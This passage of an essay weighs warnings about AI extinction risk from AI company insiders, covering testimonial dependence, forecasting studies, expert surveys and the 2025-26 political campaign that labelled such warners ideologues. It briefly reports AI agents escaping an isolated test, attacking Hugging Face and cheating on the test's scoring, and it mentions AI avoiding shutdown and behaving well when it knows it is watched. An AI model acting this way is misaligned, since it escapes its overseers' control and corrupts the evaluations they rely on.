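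According to Barnett, Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that a person can depend completely on someone else's opinion and still add support for it, as long as she depends on it critically. For example, she might check the other person's answer for errors, or at least check whether he is usually right. Lackey agreed that someone who merely parrots an opinion adds no support for it. But she thought this was because parroting is an irrational way to form beliefs, and that no general rule about dependence is needed to explain it.

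Suppose instead that the second employee in the earlier calculation starts from the first employee's report but checks it, catching half of his mistakes and never rejecting a true report. Her agreement is then twice as likely if the test was unfinished as it is if he is wrong, so it raises the probability that the test was unfinished from 31 percent to 47 percent. Although she got the claim entirely from him, her agreement is stronger evidence than that of the colleague who had an even chance of copying blindly.

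Barnett settles much of the dispute by asking how predictable the agreement was. If someone who knew the first opinion could have been certain in advance that the second person would share it, the second opinion adds nothing. This covers the blind copier, the people who all judge chickens by the same method, and Coady's example. Learning that someone has vetted the forecaster and trusts her is useful, but once we know that, learning that the person also expects a cold day adds nothing.

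Before looking at the names on a letter, a reader can ask who would have signed it whatever the facts were, since those signatures add little evidence. The informative ones come from people who might well have refused, such as an engineer who had defended the company a month earlier. Coady's reply also helps in judging endorsements by eminent scientists. If 50 researchers defer to one of them about the danger of AI, their agreement adds some evidence if they have good reasons to trust his judgment on that subject and wouldn't have trusted it otherwise. His reputation for building neural networks doesn't automatically make him a good forecaster.

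Coady also defended rumours, which he thought people usually filter for plausibility before passing them on. In a review of Coady's later book, *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) found his argument about experts persuasive but objected to his defence of rumours. Members of a group may find a false claim plausible because it fits other false beliefs they share. A group that already expects AI companies to be reckless would probably pass on a story about a reckless one with very little checking.

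But Alexandra makes an exception for workplaces, where research going back to the 1940s has found that rumours tend to be accurate and become more so as they spread. The subject matters to the people who pass the story on, several of them usually know something about it, and colleagues remember who has been unreliable. This is some reason to take second-hand reports from inside AI companies seriously, especially when they are about the employees' own workplace. Daniel Kokotajlo's report about a test in India was partly about another company, Microsoft, and only some of his colleagues could have checked that part.

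### When dependence helps

Dependence can also make a report more informative. *Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proves that there are exceptions to the traditional view that dependence merely makes reports redundant. Dependence helps when the reader has only part of the testimony or when the reports conflict.

The first case is common with employees, since many who know something never speak in public. Suppose three engineers separately check whether a safety test was finished, each with the 80 and 20 percent rates used above, and a fourth asks all three and adopts the majority view. The fourth adds nothing if the reader has already heard from the three, but if the reader hears only from her, her reliance on them makes her report stronger evidence. The majority would report an unfinished test 90 percent of the time if the test was unfinished and 10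 percent of the time if it was finished, so her report raises the probability that it was unfinished from 10 percent to 49 percent. A report from one engineer who checked alone would raise it only to 31 percent.

A spokesperson for a well-connected group may therefore be a better source than someone who has spoken to nobody. It would be a mistake to discount her for talking to her colleagues and also ignore what they told her. This holds in the example only because they checked separately. If all three had relied on one rumour, she would be no better informed than any of them.

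Conflicting reports can also be informative. A doctor who still disagrees with a colleague's diagnosis after seeing it may have spotted something in it that she would have missed working alone. Similarly, a member of the AI safety community who rejects one of its arguments after hearing them all may deserve more attention than an outsider who rejects it without hearing it.

The value of agreement among connected people soon becomes too hard to calculate exactly. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) warn that intuition is an unreliable guide to the value of independence. They also argue that the usual probabilistic method, in its present form, can't handle many common real situations even in principle. For a letter with hundreds of signatories, a reader would need to know how much each signatory had influenced every other. Nobody has that information, so the best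 anyone can offer is a rough range.

### How people judge agreement

People sometimes take independence into account. In *Information Utility and the Multiple Source Effect* (1987), the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty studied why several speakers tend to persuade an audience better than one speaker presenting the same arguments. The advantage depended on the speakers seeming independent, and describing them as members of a committee undermined it. Harkins and Petty thought people expect separate sources to draw on separate knowledge, and so think harder about what those sources say.

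Other experiments are less encouraging. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) compared a true consensus, in which the agreeing sources relied on independent primary sources, with a false one, in which they all relied on the same primary source. In four experiments, participants were equally confident in both. This held even when they had just said that a true consensus was more believable.

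Later studies have had mixed results. *Social influence and informational independence* mentions one recent study in which participants gave less weight to dependent information and another in which they did not. The results may differ because a committee is obviously a group, whereas a reader has to follow the references to discover that five articles have a single source.

People reading news about AI often see one source repeated in many articles. When a researcher resigns with a dramatic post, a dozen outlets may report it within a day. A reader who sees several of the articles can easily think that several sources have confirmed the warning, when all of them quote the same post. A dismissal can spread in the same way. If ten commentators call the researcher a doomer because of one investor's remark, they are all repeating one opinion.

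People can also give connected sources too little weight. *Integrating dependent evidence* reports that ordinary reasoners preferred to avoid dependent evidence, even when the dependence made it more informative. The ideology charge appeals to this tendency. But even strongly dependent people are worth at least one source if any of them is reliable, so showing that a letter's signatories know one another doesn't justify throwing out the whole letter.

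### Sincerity and accuracy

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested how audiences deal with two ways a speaker can mislead them. A speaker has what they called a knowledge bias when his background has given him a distorted view of the facts, and a reporting bias when he is unwilling to state the facts as he sees them.

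Participants in one study read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment, along with information about his background or his audience. Those who learned that he was addressing environmentalists could suspect him of telling the audience what it wanted to hear, and they tended to doubt his sincerity. Those who learned that he had long been committed to environmental causes could think him sincere but one-sided. He was most persuasive when participants would not have expected his position from his background or his audience.

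The ideology charge is that employees' beliefs are skewed (a knowledge bias), and the marketing charge is that employees misreport what they believe (a reporting bias). An employee's giving up money in order to speak, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do, is strong evidence against the marketing charge but little evidence against the ideology charge.

How much a sacrifice adds to a warning depends on how reliable the speaker is when sincere. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an employee is warning for personal gain and would do so whatever the facts were, and that giving up the money removes this doubt completely. If he is a careful observer who would sincerely warn 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent when it is not, his warning raises the reader's estimate of the danger from 10 percent to 14 percent without the sacrifice, and to 31 percent with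 it. If he is the worried employee, with rates of 90 and 60 percent, his warning raises the estimate to 12 percent without the sacrifice and 14 percent with it. Giving up more money could not raise it further, because the reader is already certain that he is sincere.

An employee with a family and a mortgage may keep his shares and still report accurately what he saw, so keeping them doesn't prove he is insincere. A financial interest can also bias people who are being honest. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may reflect which drugs the companies chose to test, but researchers can also favour a sponsor's drug without meaning to. Employees who hold shares in an AI company and see little danger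 in its products may be biased in the same way.

A sacrifice may also be slight evidence that a warning is accurate, since an employee who has seen a damning document has more reason to risk his savings than one who is only vaguely uneasy. But deep conviction would make a person willing to take that risk too, whether or not he had seen a document, so the reader has to find out what he saw.

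## Whether shared assumptions explain the high risk estimates

The ideology charge is strongest against forecasts, because people who share a few assumptions about how AI will behave can all make the same mistake. Open Philanthropy, the community's best-known funder, paid for a study that provides some of the best evidence that such assumptions drive the high estimates.

### Eight weeks of argument

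In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on dangers to humanity. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly studied the arguments.

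FRI tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. They began their search for this second group with names from Open Philanthropy's staff.

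The sceptics prepared by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

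| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

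The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, averaged over the possible answers.

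This is the best evidence for the charge. Employees of AI companies know more than outsiders about current models and plans for the next ones. But if learning what AI can do by 2030 would hardly narrow the gap between high and low risk estimates, then what an employee has seen at work probably isn't the main reason her estimate is more than a hundred times a sceptic's.

The groups differed more in their general outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn would be whether their own peers had changed their minds. The researchers thought this was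 probably because people expect their peers to change their minds for good reasons, but they couldn't rule out that people were simply deferring to their peers.

A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the concerned group may have relied on long arguments because of the position it was defending rather than a taste for theory. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

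Another reader replied that this was probably true but didn't solve the concerned group's problem. If an argument doesn't persuade smart people chosen for their accuracy, the reader wrote, it is probably not good enough to overcome the general rule that long, complicated arguments about the future are wrong. The reader also thought AI safety researchers had more reason to be biased than superforecasters, because the researchers are some of the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses very little by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 percent.

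The study's limits weaken the case for the charge. The researchers chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how far apart experts usually are. The 5 percent figure covers only one question and is an average. An unlikely discovery could change someone's mind much more, and several discoveries together could close more of the gap. FRI points out that if one question could settle most of a dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less to begin with.

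The groups also agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. Both saw about a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant saw a 40 percent chance, and the median sceptic a 30 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a severe drop in well-being over the next thousand years. They disagreed mostly about timing. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

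### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a similar division in a wider group. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, and analysed 111 responses. He found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

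People who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less likely to hold the tool view. Field asked respondents about "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their human supervisors. Among those who knew the term well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Most respondents (63 percent) had either never heard of the term or knew it only by name. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

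A critic could reply that many people learn such terms from the community's forums and courses, so knowing them may be a sign that someone has absorbed its outlook. Or people may read about the subject because they are already worried. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations. The link is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the belief that the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

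The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. Field acknowledged that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Even so, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including most of the academics and industry engineers.

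Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings, including an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. None changed participants' opinions by a statistically significant amount. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result fits FRI's finding that argument alone rarely changes people's minds on this question.

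### The case for treating AI as normal

The best-known defence of the sceptical outlook is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. They say openly that this is a worldview, and they treat the belief in a coming superintelligence as a rival one. Unlike most people who use the word "doomer", they give reasons for preferring their own view.

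Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument is that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what is technically possible, because institutions and regulators slow it down. A technology goes through invention, when researchers find new methods; innovation, when companies build products with them; and diffusion, when people and organisations adopt the products. Benchmark and exam scores measure progress in invention and are a poor guide to diffusion. If they are right, people will have time to notice failures and correct them before AI controls anything vital.

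In a 2024 essay, they also argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can calculate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and scientists have well-tested theories for some other risks. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor a well-tested theory, so they rely on personal judgment. No one can measure their skill at predicting events this rare.

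People who take the danger seriously concede much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), economists who built the risk into a growth model found expert guesses ranging from 0 to almost 100 percent and declined to make their own prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, which would help under either worldview. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens summarises their argument as a warning that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. She thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about how much the labour market will have changed by 2035. But she objects that gradual adoption doesn't show that AI is normal, because its effects could arrive gradually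 at first and still become unlike those of any earlier technology.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against accidents inside the AI companies, which use their systems long before hospitals or banks do. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. The incident was far from an extinction event, and people regained control, but it did not require anyone outside OpenAI to adopt the agents first.

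In response to the objection to probabilities, AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that every policy already relies on a guess about the future. A government that leaves AI alone because risk estimates are unreliable is still guessing that the danger is small or that others will handle it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should choose a policy because an estimate is 20 percent rather than 10, but the uncertainty they describe is not a reason to assume that the risk is close to zero.

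### What researchers outside the community think

If high estimates came only from the community's assumptions, AI researchers who have little contact with it would mostly think the risk is negligible. AI Impacts, a research group connected to the AI safety community, has tested this by surveying published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The last two surveys went to nearly everyone who could be reached and had recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals. The fourth survey was conducted in December 2024, but its results were not published until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the main figures. The question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

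| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median estimate | 5% | 10% |
| Mean estimate | 16.2% | 18.3% |

In 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that 38 to 51 percent gave at least 10 percent, depending on the wording.

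The obvious objection is that worried researchers are more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI. This kind of selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject. The organisers asked them a slightly altered version of the same question beforehand, and the median answer was about 50 percent.

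AI Impacts took several steps to avoid this. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", it paid people to take part, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. The most useful check was to look at people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no strong reason to seek out the survey. Their median estimate was also 5 percent.

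That last result is good evidence that the worry doesn't depend on belonging to the community. But some of the people who gave that estimate could barely remember thinking about the subject, which is a reason not to rely on the number.

Another problem with the wording is that the question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the estimate is for literal extinction. Small changes in a question can also have large effects. In 2024, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098.

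People may also write "5 percent" when they mean something far smaller. In research published in 2023, FRI gave one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5, and that FRI has seen the effect only once. This is a fair defence of the median, but such a large effect is a reason for caution about the exact figures.

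In another survey, researchers asked more than 4,000 AI scientists an open question about their main concern, and only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts reports that the survey had a response rate of 4 percent. The result is compatible with high risk estimates, since a person can think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster by 2100 and still worry more about the deepfakes already in circulation. In AI Impacts' own fourth survey, 83 percent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

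Experts also give high estimates for catastrophes well short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to have a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

Chatbots' estimates of the risk add almost no evidence, because they probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Kauk (2026) gives this warning in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, after asking 241 models the question from the 2023 survey.

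The surveys make it very hard to maintain that only effective altruists see a substantial risk, but they support some employees' estimates much better than others. According to SMARTmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which is close to the researchers' median. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, also says more than 10 percent, but within the next decade, a much shorter period than the survey question covered.

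Other insiders give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, and a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Most surveyed researchers give much lower figures. Shared assumptions could explain the difference, but so could knowledge of unpublished systems, especially since AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies. Anyone who gives such a high estimate should be able to explain which of these it rests on.

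### Track records

Both sides have made predictions that readers can now check. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that someone who missed the date could take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander is a friendly judge, because he helped Kokotajlo with his next forecast.

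That forecast was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own programming and reach superintelligence within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the project's later review of its own forecast, found that progress had run at 58 to 66 percent of the scenario's pace. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but the project considered this a worse measure and led with the lower figure.

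For example, they had expected the best model to score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but progress was slower. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* moved the leap to superintelligence from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

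The forecasts in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) have also had mixed results. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks as wrong his prediction that secret American algorithms would create a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. It leaves his forecast of AGI by 2027 open.

The sceptics and the mainstream experts have tended to err in the other direction, by predicting slower progress than occurred. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'.

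The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed forecasters again in the spring of 2026, using METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR added a much stronger model, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In a separate 2026 report on the future of AI research, FRI said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

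*AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025, while many experts have underestimated its progress. That is a reason to take seriously what the people giving these warnings predict AI will be able to do, but to expect some of it to happen later than they predict.

It is much weaker support for their forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried forecaster puts the chance that someone builds very powerful AI at 80 percent, the chance that it then escapes control at 50 percent, and the chance that nobody stops it in time at 50 percent. Multiplied together, these give a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A sceptic accepts the first figure but puts the other two at 5 percent each, which gives 0.2 percent. If powerful AI then arrives, the first figure becomes 100 percent for both. The worried forecaster's estimate rises to 25 percent and the sceptic's to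 0.25 percent, so they still differ by a factor of a hundred.

This matches Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that most questions about AI's abilities were not strong cruxes. The speed of AI progress still matters somewhat, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

Forecasts of smaller harms would be a better test, because those harms depend on whether people can control AI and respond to what it does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, experts predicted that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be roughly 52 percent higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. A forecaster who does well on several questions like this deserves more trust about catastrophe than one who has only predicted benchmark scores, though predicting cybercrime is still very different from predicting extinction.

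### What the low estimates assume

A sceptic's estimate of 0.12 percent rests on assumptions too. The median sceptic in FRI's study was 90 percent confident that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but did not expect it to displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450. On this view, people would stay in charge of machines that out-think them for about 350 years. Some sceptics argued that physical abilities are important and that many tasks would still need humans, but these are also theoretical claims about a situation nobody has seen.

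Arguments from history also depend on an assumption, because history doesn't show which comparison is right for AI. No technology has wiped out humanity, which suggests that the risk is low, but humans have wiped out many less intelligent species, which suggests that it is high.

Low figures can also look more precise than they are. The sceptics' first estimates ranged from one in a billion to 3 percent, so the highest was 30 million times the lowest. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to unreliable probabilities applies equally to Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent and to Kokotajlo's 70 percent.

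Suppose a reader strongly suspects the concerned group of ideology, so she gives its outlook only a 1 in 10 chance of being right and otherwise accepts the sceptics'. Her estimate of the risk is then 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.12, or about 2.1 percent. The calculation is crude, because both groups' figures are guesses, but the result is still far above the sceptics' median. One of the sceptics said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

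### Telling whether an estimate responds to evidence

An estimate can rest on a worldview and still respond to evidence. The simplest way to check whether it does is to ask the person who holds it, before a result is known, how each possible result would change it. The answers are consistent only if the average of the possible new estimates, weighted by how likely the person thinks each result is, equals the current estimate.

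Figures from Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent names a finding that she thinks has a 20 percent chance of turning up by 2030. Her estimate will drop to 6.2 percent if it does and rise to 29.7 percent if it doesn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, which equals her current 25 percent. A person who says a bad result would raise her estimate but a good result would leave it unchanged has either made a mistake or already made up her mind.

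Either side can make this mistake. A worried person may treat an AI's misbehaviour in a test as proof of danger, and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Good behaviour may be weak evidence if the AI can tell that it is being tested, but it should still lower the risk estimate a little. A sceptic may reject theoretical arguments because nobody has demonstrated the danger, then reject each demonstration as artificial. FRI's sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, so it is fair to ask them whether the attack on Hugging Face did. They could reasonably raise their estimates only slightly, since the agents seem to have been trying to beat a test rather than seize power. But a sceptic who doesn't raise their estimate at all should be able to describe an event that would make them do so.

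Past changes to a forecast are also useful evidence, particularly if they go in both directions. The AI Futures Project pushed its dates back when 2025 fell short of its scenario. By November 2026 it had published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists in its references. But these changes are about timing, and a person can revise dates every few months without reconsidering whether AI will be dangerous when it arrives.

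A change of mind about the danger itself is more informative if the person explains it. In September 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). How much weight his statement deserves depends on whether he changed his mind because of new results or because of his colleagues' alarm.

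One concerned participant in FRI's study lowered his estimate from 60 to 30 percent during the project. He explained that this was partly because public attention and a statement by leading figures in the field had made a slowdown more likely. The community's assumptions may have strongly influenced his starting figure, but it also depended on public developments that anyone can observe. By his own reasoning, he should raise his estimate again if a slowdown becomes less likely.

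## Telling a label from an answer: the public campaign of 2025 and 2026

A critic can accurately describe the beliefs, friends and funders of someone who gives a warning without answering the warning. Philosophers have long studied replies of this kind, and their work suggests five questions for telling whether a reply answers a warning or only labels the person who gave it. The questions can be applied to many examples from 2025 and 2026, when officials and advisers around President Trump made the charge of ideology part of their case against regulating AI.

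### Replies aimed at the speaker

A circumstantial ad hominem attacks an argument by pointing to the speaker's affiliations or interests. Suppose an engineer says that her company released a system before finishing a safety test, and a critic replies that she once had a grant from an effective-altruist funder. The grant may be real, but it isn't evidence about whether the company finished the test.

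People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a belief true or false by how someone came to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is a poor reason to believe something about chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure. An employee who picked up a belief about AI at a campus reading group may also be right. The belief's origin matters most when nobody can offer any other reason for it.

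Critics poison the well when they discredit a speaker in advance, so that listeners distrust what the speaker says next. The theologian John Henry Newman made the phrase famous in 1864, after the novelist Charles Kingsley wrote that Catholic priests did not value truth for its own sake. Newman complained that readers would suspect everything he said in reply. Calling AI safety researchers a cult puts them in a similar position, because listeners can dismiss even a calm, detailed answer as what a clever cult member would say.

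C. S. Lewis called a related habit "Bulverism" in an essay from the 1940s. His invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, is five when he hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he doesn't need to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how he became so silly. Lewis's rule was that you must show that someone is wrong before you explain how they came to be wrong. Vinod Khosla broke it in 2023 if he meant his remark about the OpenAI directors' "wrong religion" as proof that they were wrong.

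### When bias is a fair objection

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote several books about such arguments, thought they are often reasonable. A biased person is less likely to have weighed the evidence on both sides, so listeners have some reason to find her conclusion less plausible. In Walton's view, the critic goes wrong by treating this doubt as a refutation or using it to stop the discussion.

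He also thought that whether one-sidedness is a fault depends on the kind of conversation. People accept it from a defence lawyer because they know it is her job, but it is a serious fault in a judge, an auditor, or anyone who pretends to weigh both sides while pushing one.

Bias matters more when a speaker asks for trust than when she gives reasons. If an engineer says, "I can't tell you what I saw, but it frightened me", listeners have only her word, so her history and ties are relevant. If she publishes the test log, a critic has to address the evidence in it. Most warnings from employees combine reasons with appeals for trust, and a critic can fairly raise bias against the parts that rest on trust.

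*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar allowance by citing the idea that intelligent people may use their intelligence to dismiss evidence against their own views, which might apply to AI researchers who expect a disaster. It still concludes that readers should judge an argument "on its merits and not the pedigree of its proponent".

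### Five questions to ask of a reply

1. Does the critic state the claim? Lewis's rule requires it, because nobody can show that a claim is wrong without saying what it is. The best sign is a version that the warner would accept.
2. Would the objection stand if the speaker were anonymous? "The log shows that the company finished the test" would. "She had a grant from an EA funder" would not, although it may be a reason to trust her less where there is only her word.
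3. Does the critic say what evidence would count? A belief with a poor origin can turn out to be true, so a critic who is interested in its truth should be able to name a test result or an event that would support it.
4. Does the critic apply the same standard to themselves and their allies? If money from a worried donor discredits a researcher, then shares in AI companies should discredit an investor who sees no danger.
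5. Does the critic treat a denial as proof? If "I'm not a member" confirms membership, the accused person has no way to reply, and the well is poisoned.

These questions test only the reply to a warning, and the warning can be false even if every reply to it is bad. A critic also doesn't need to write a long refutation when the person giving the warning offered no reasons for it.

### How the label became official language

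In 2025 the label came mostly from individuals. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective-altruist billionaires, Fortune reported that November. Sacks also suggests that companies like Anthropic talk about safety so that new rules will hurt their competitors, according to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026). He wrote that the ultimate aim was "Global AI Governance", which he called a "massive power grab". These are three different accusations, about ideology, commercial interest and a hidden political plan.

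That year Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* applied the label to Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the government. An unnamed former Defense Department official said Matheny had been placing people with an "AI-doomerism worldview" in government. A RAND spokesperson rejected the description.

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a contract dispute with Anthropic months before the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that operate without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, dismissed the company's outlook as "defective altruism".

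The campaign grew quickly in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone. DataRepublican recalls in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* that right-wing influencers soon asked whether the whole thing was a campaign. One of them, Kevin Bass, traced funding and pointed to METR, the non-profit that tests AI models. Amodei published his call that weekend, and chip makers' shares fell on Monday 14 September.

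Trump responded the same day. He told an industry audience by phone that "the whole thing is a hoax", Scribner reports. On social media he compared fears of AI to the investigation of his links with Russia and to his own impeachments. He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said it pleased only China. Meanwhile The Free Press, an American news site, published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay by Palantir's technology chief (Sankar, 2026). It called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse".

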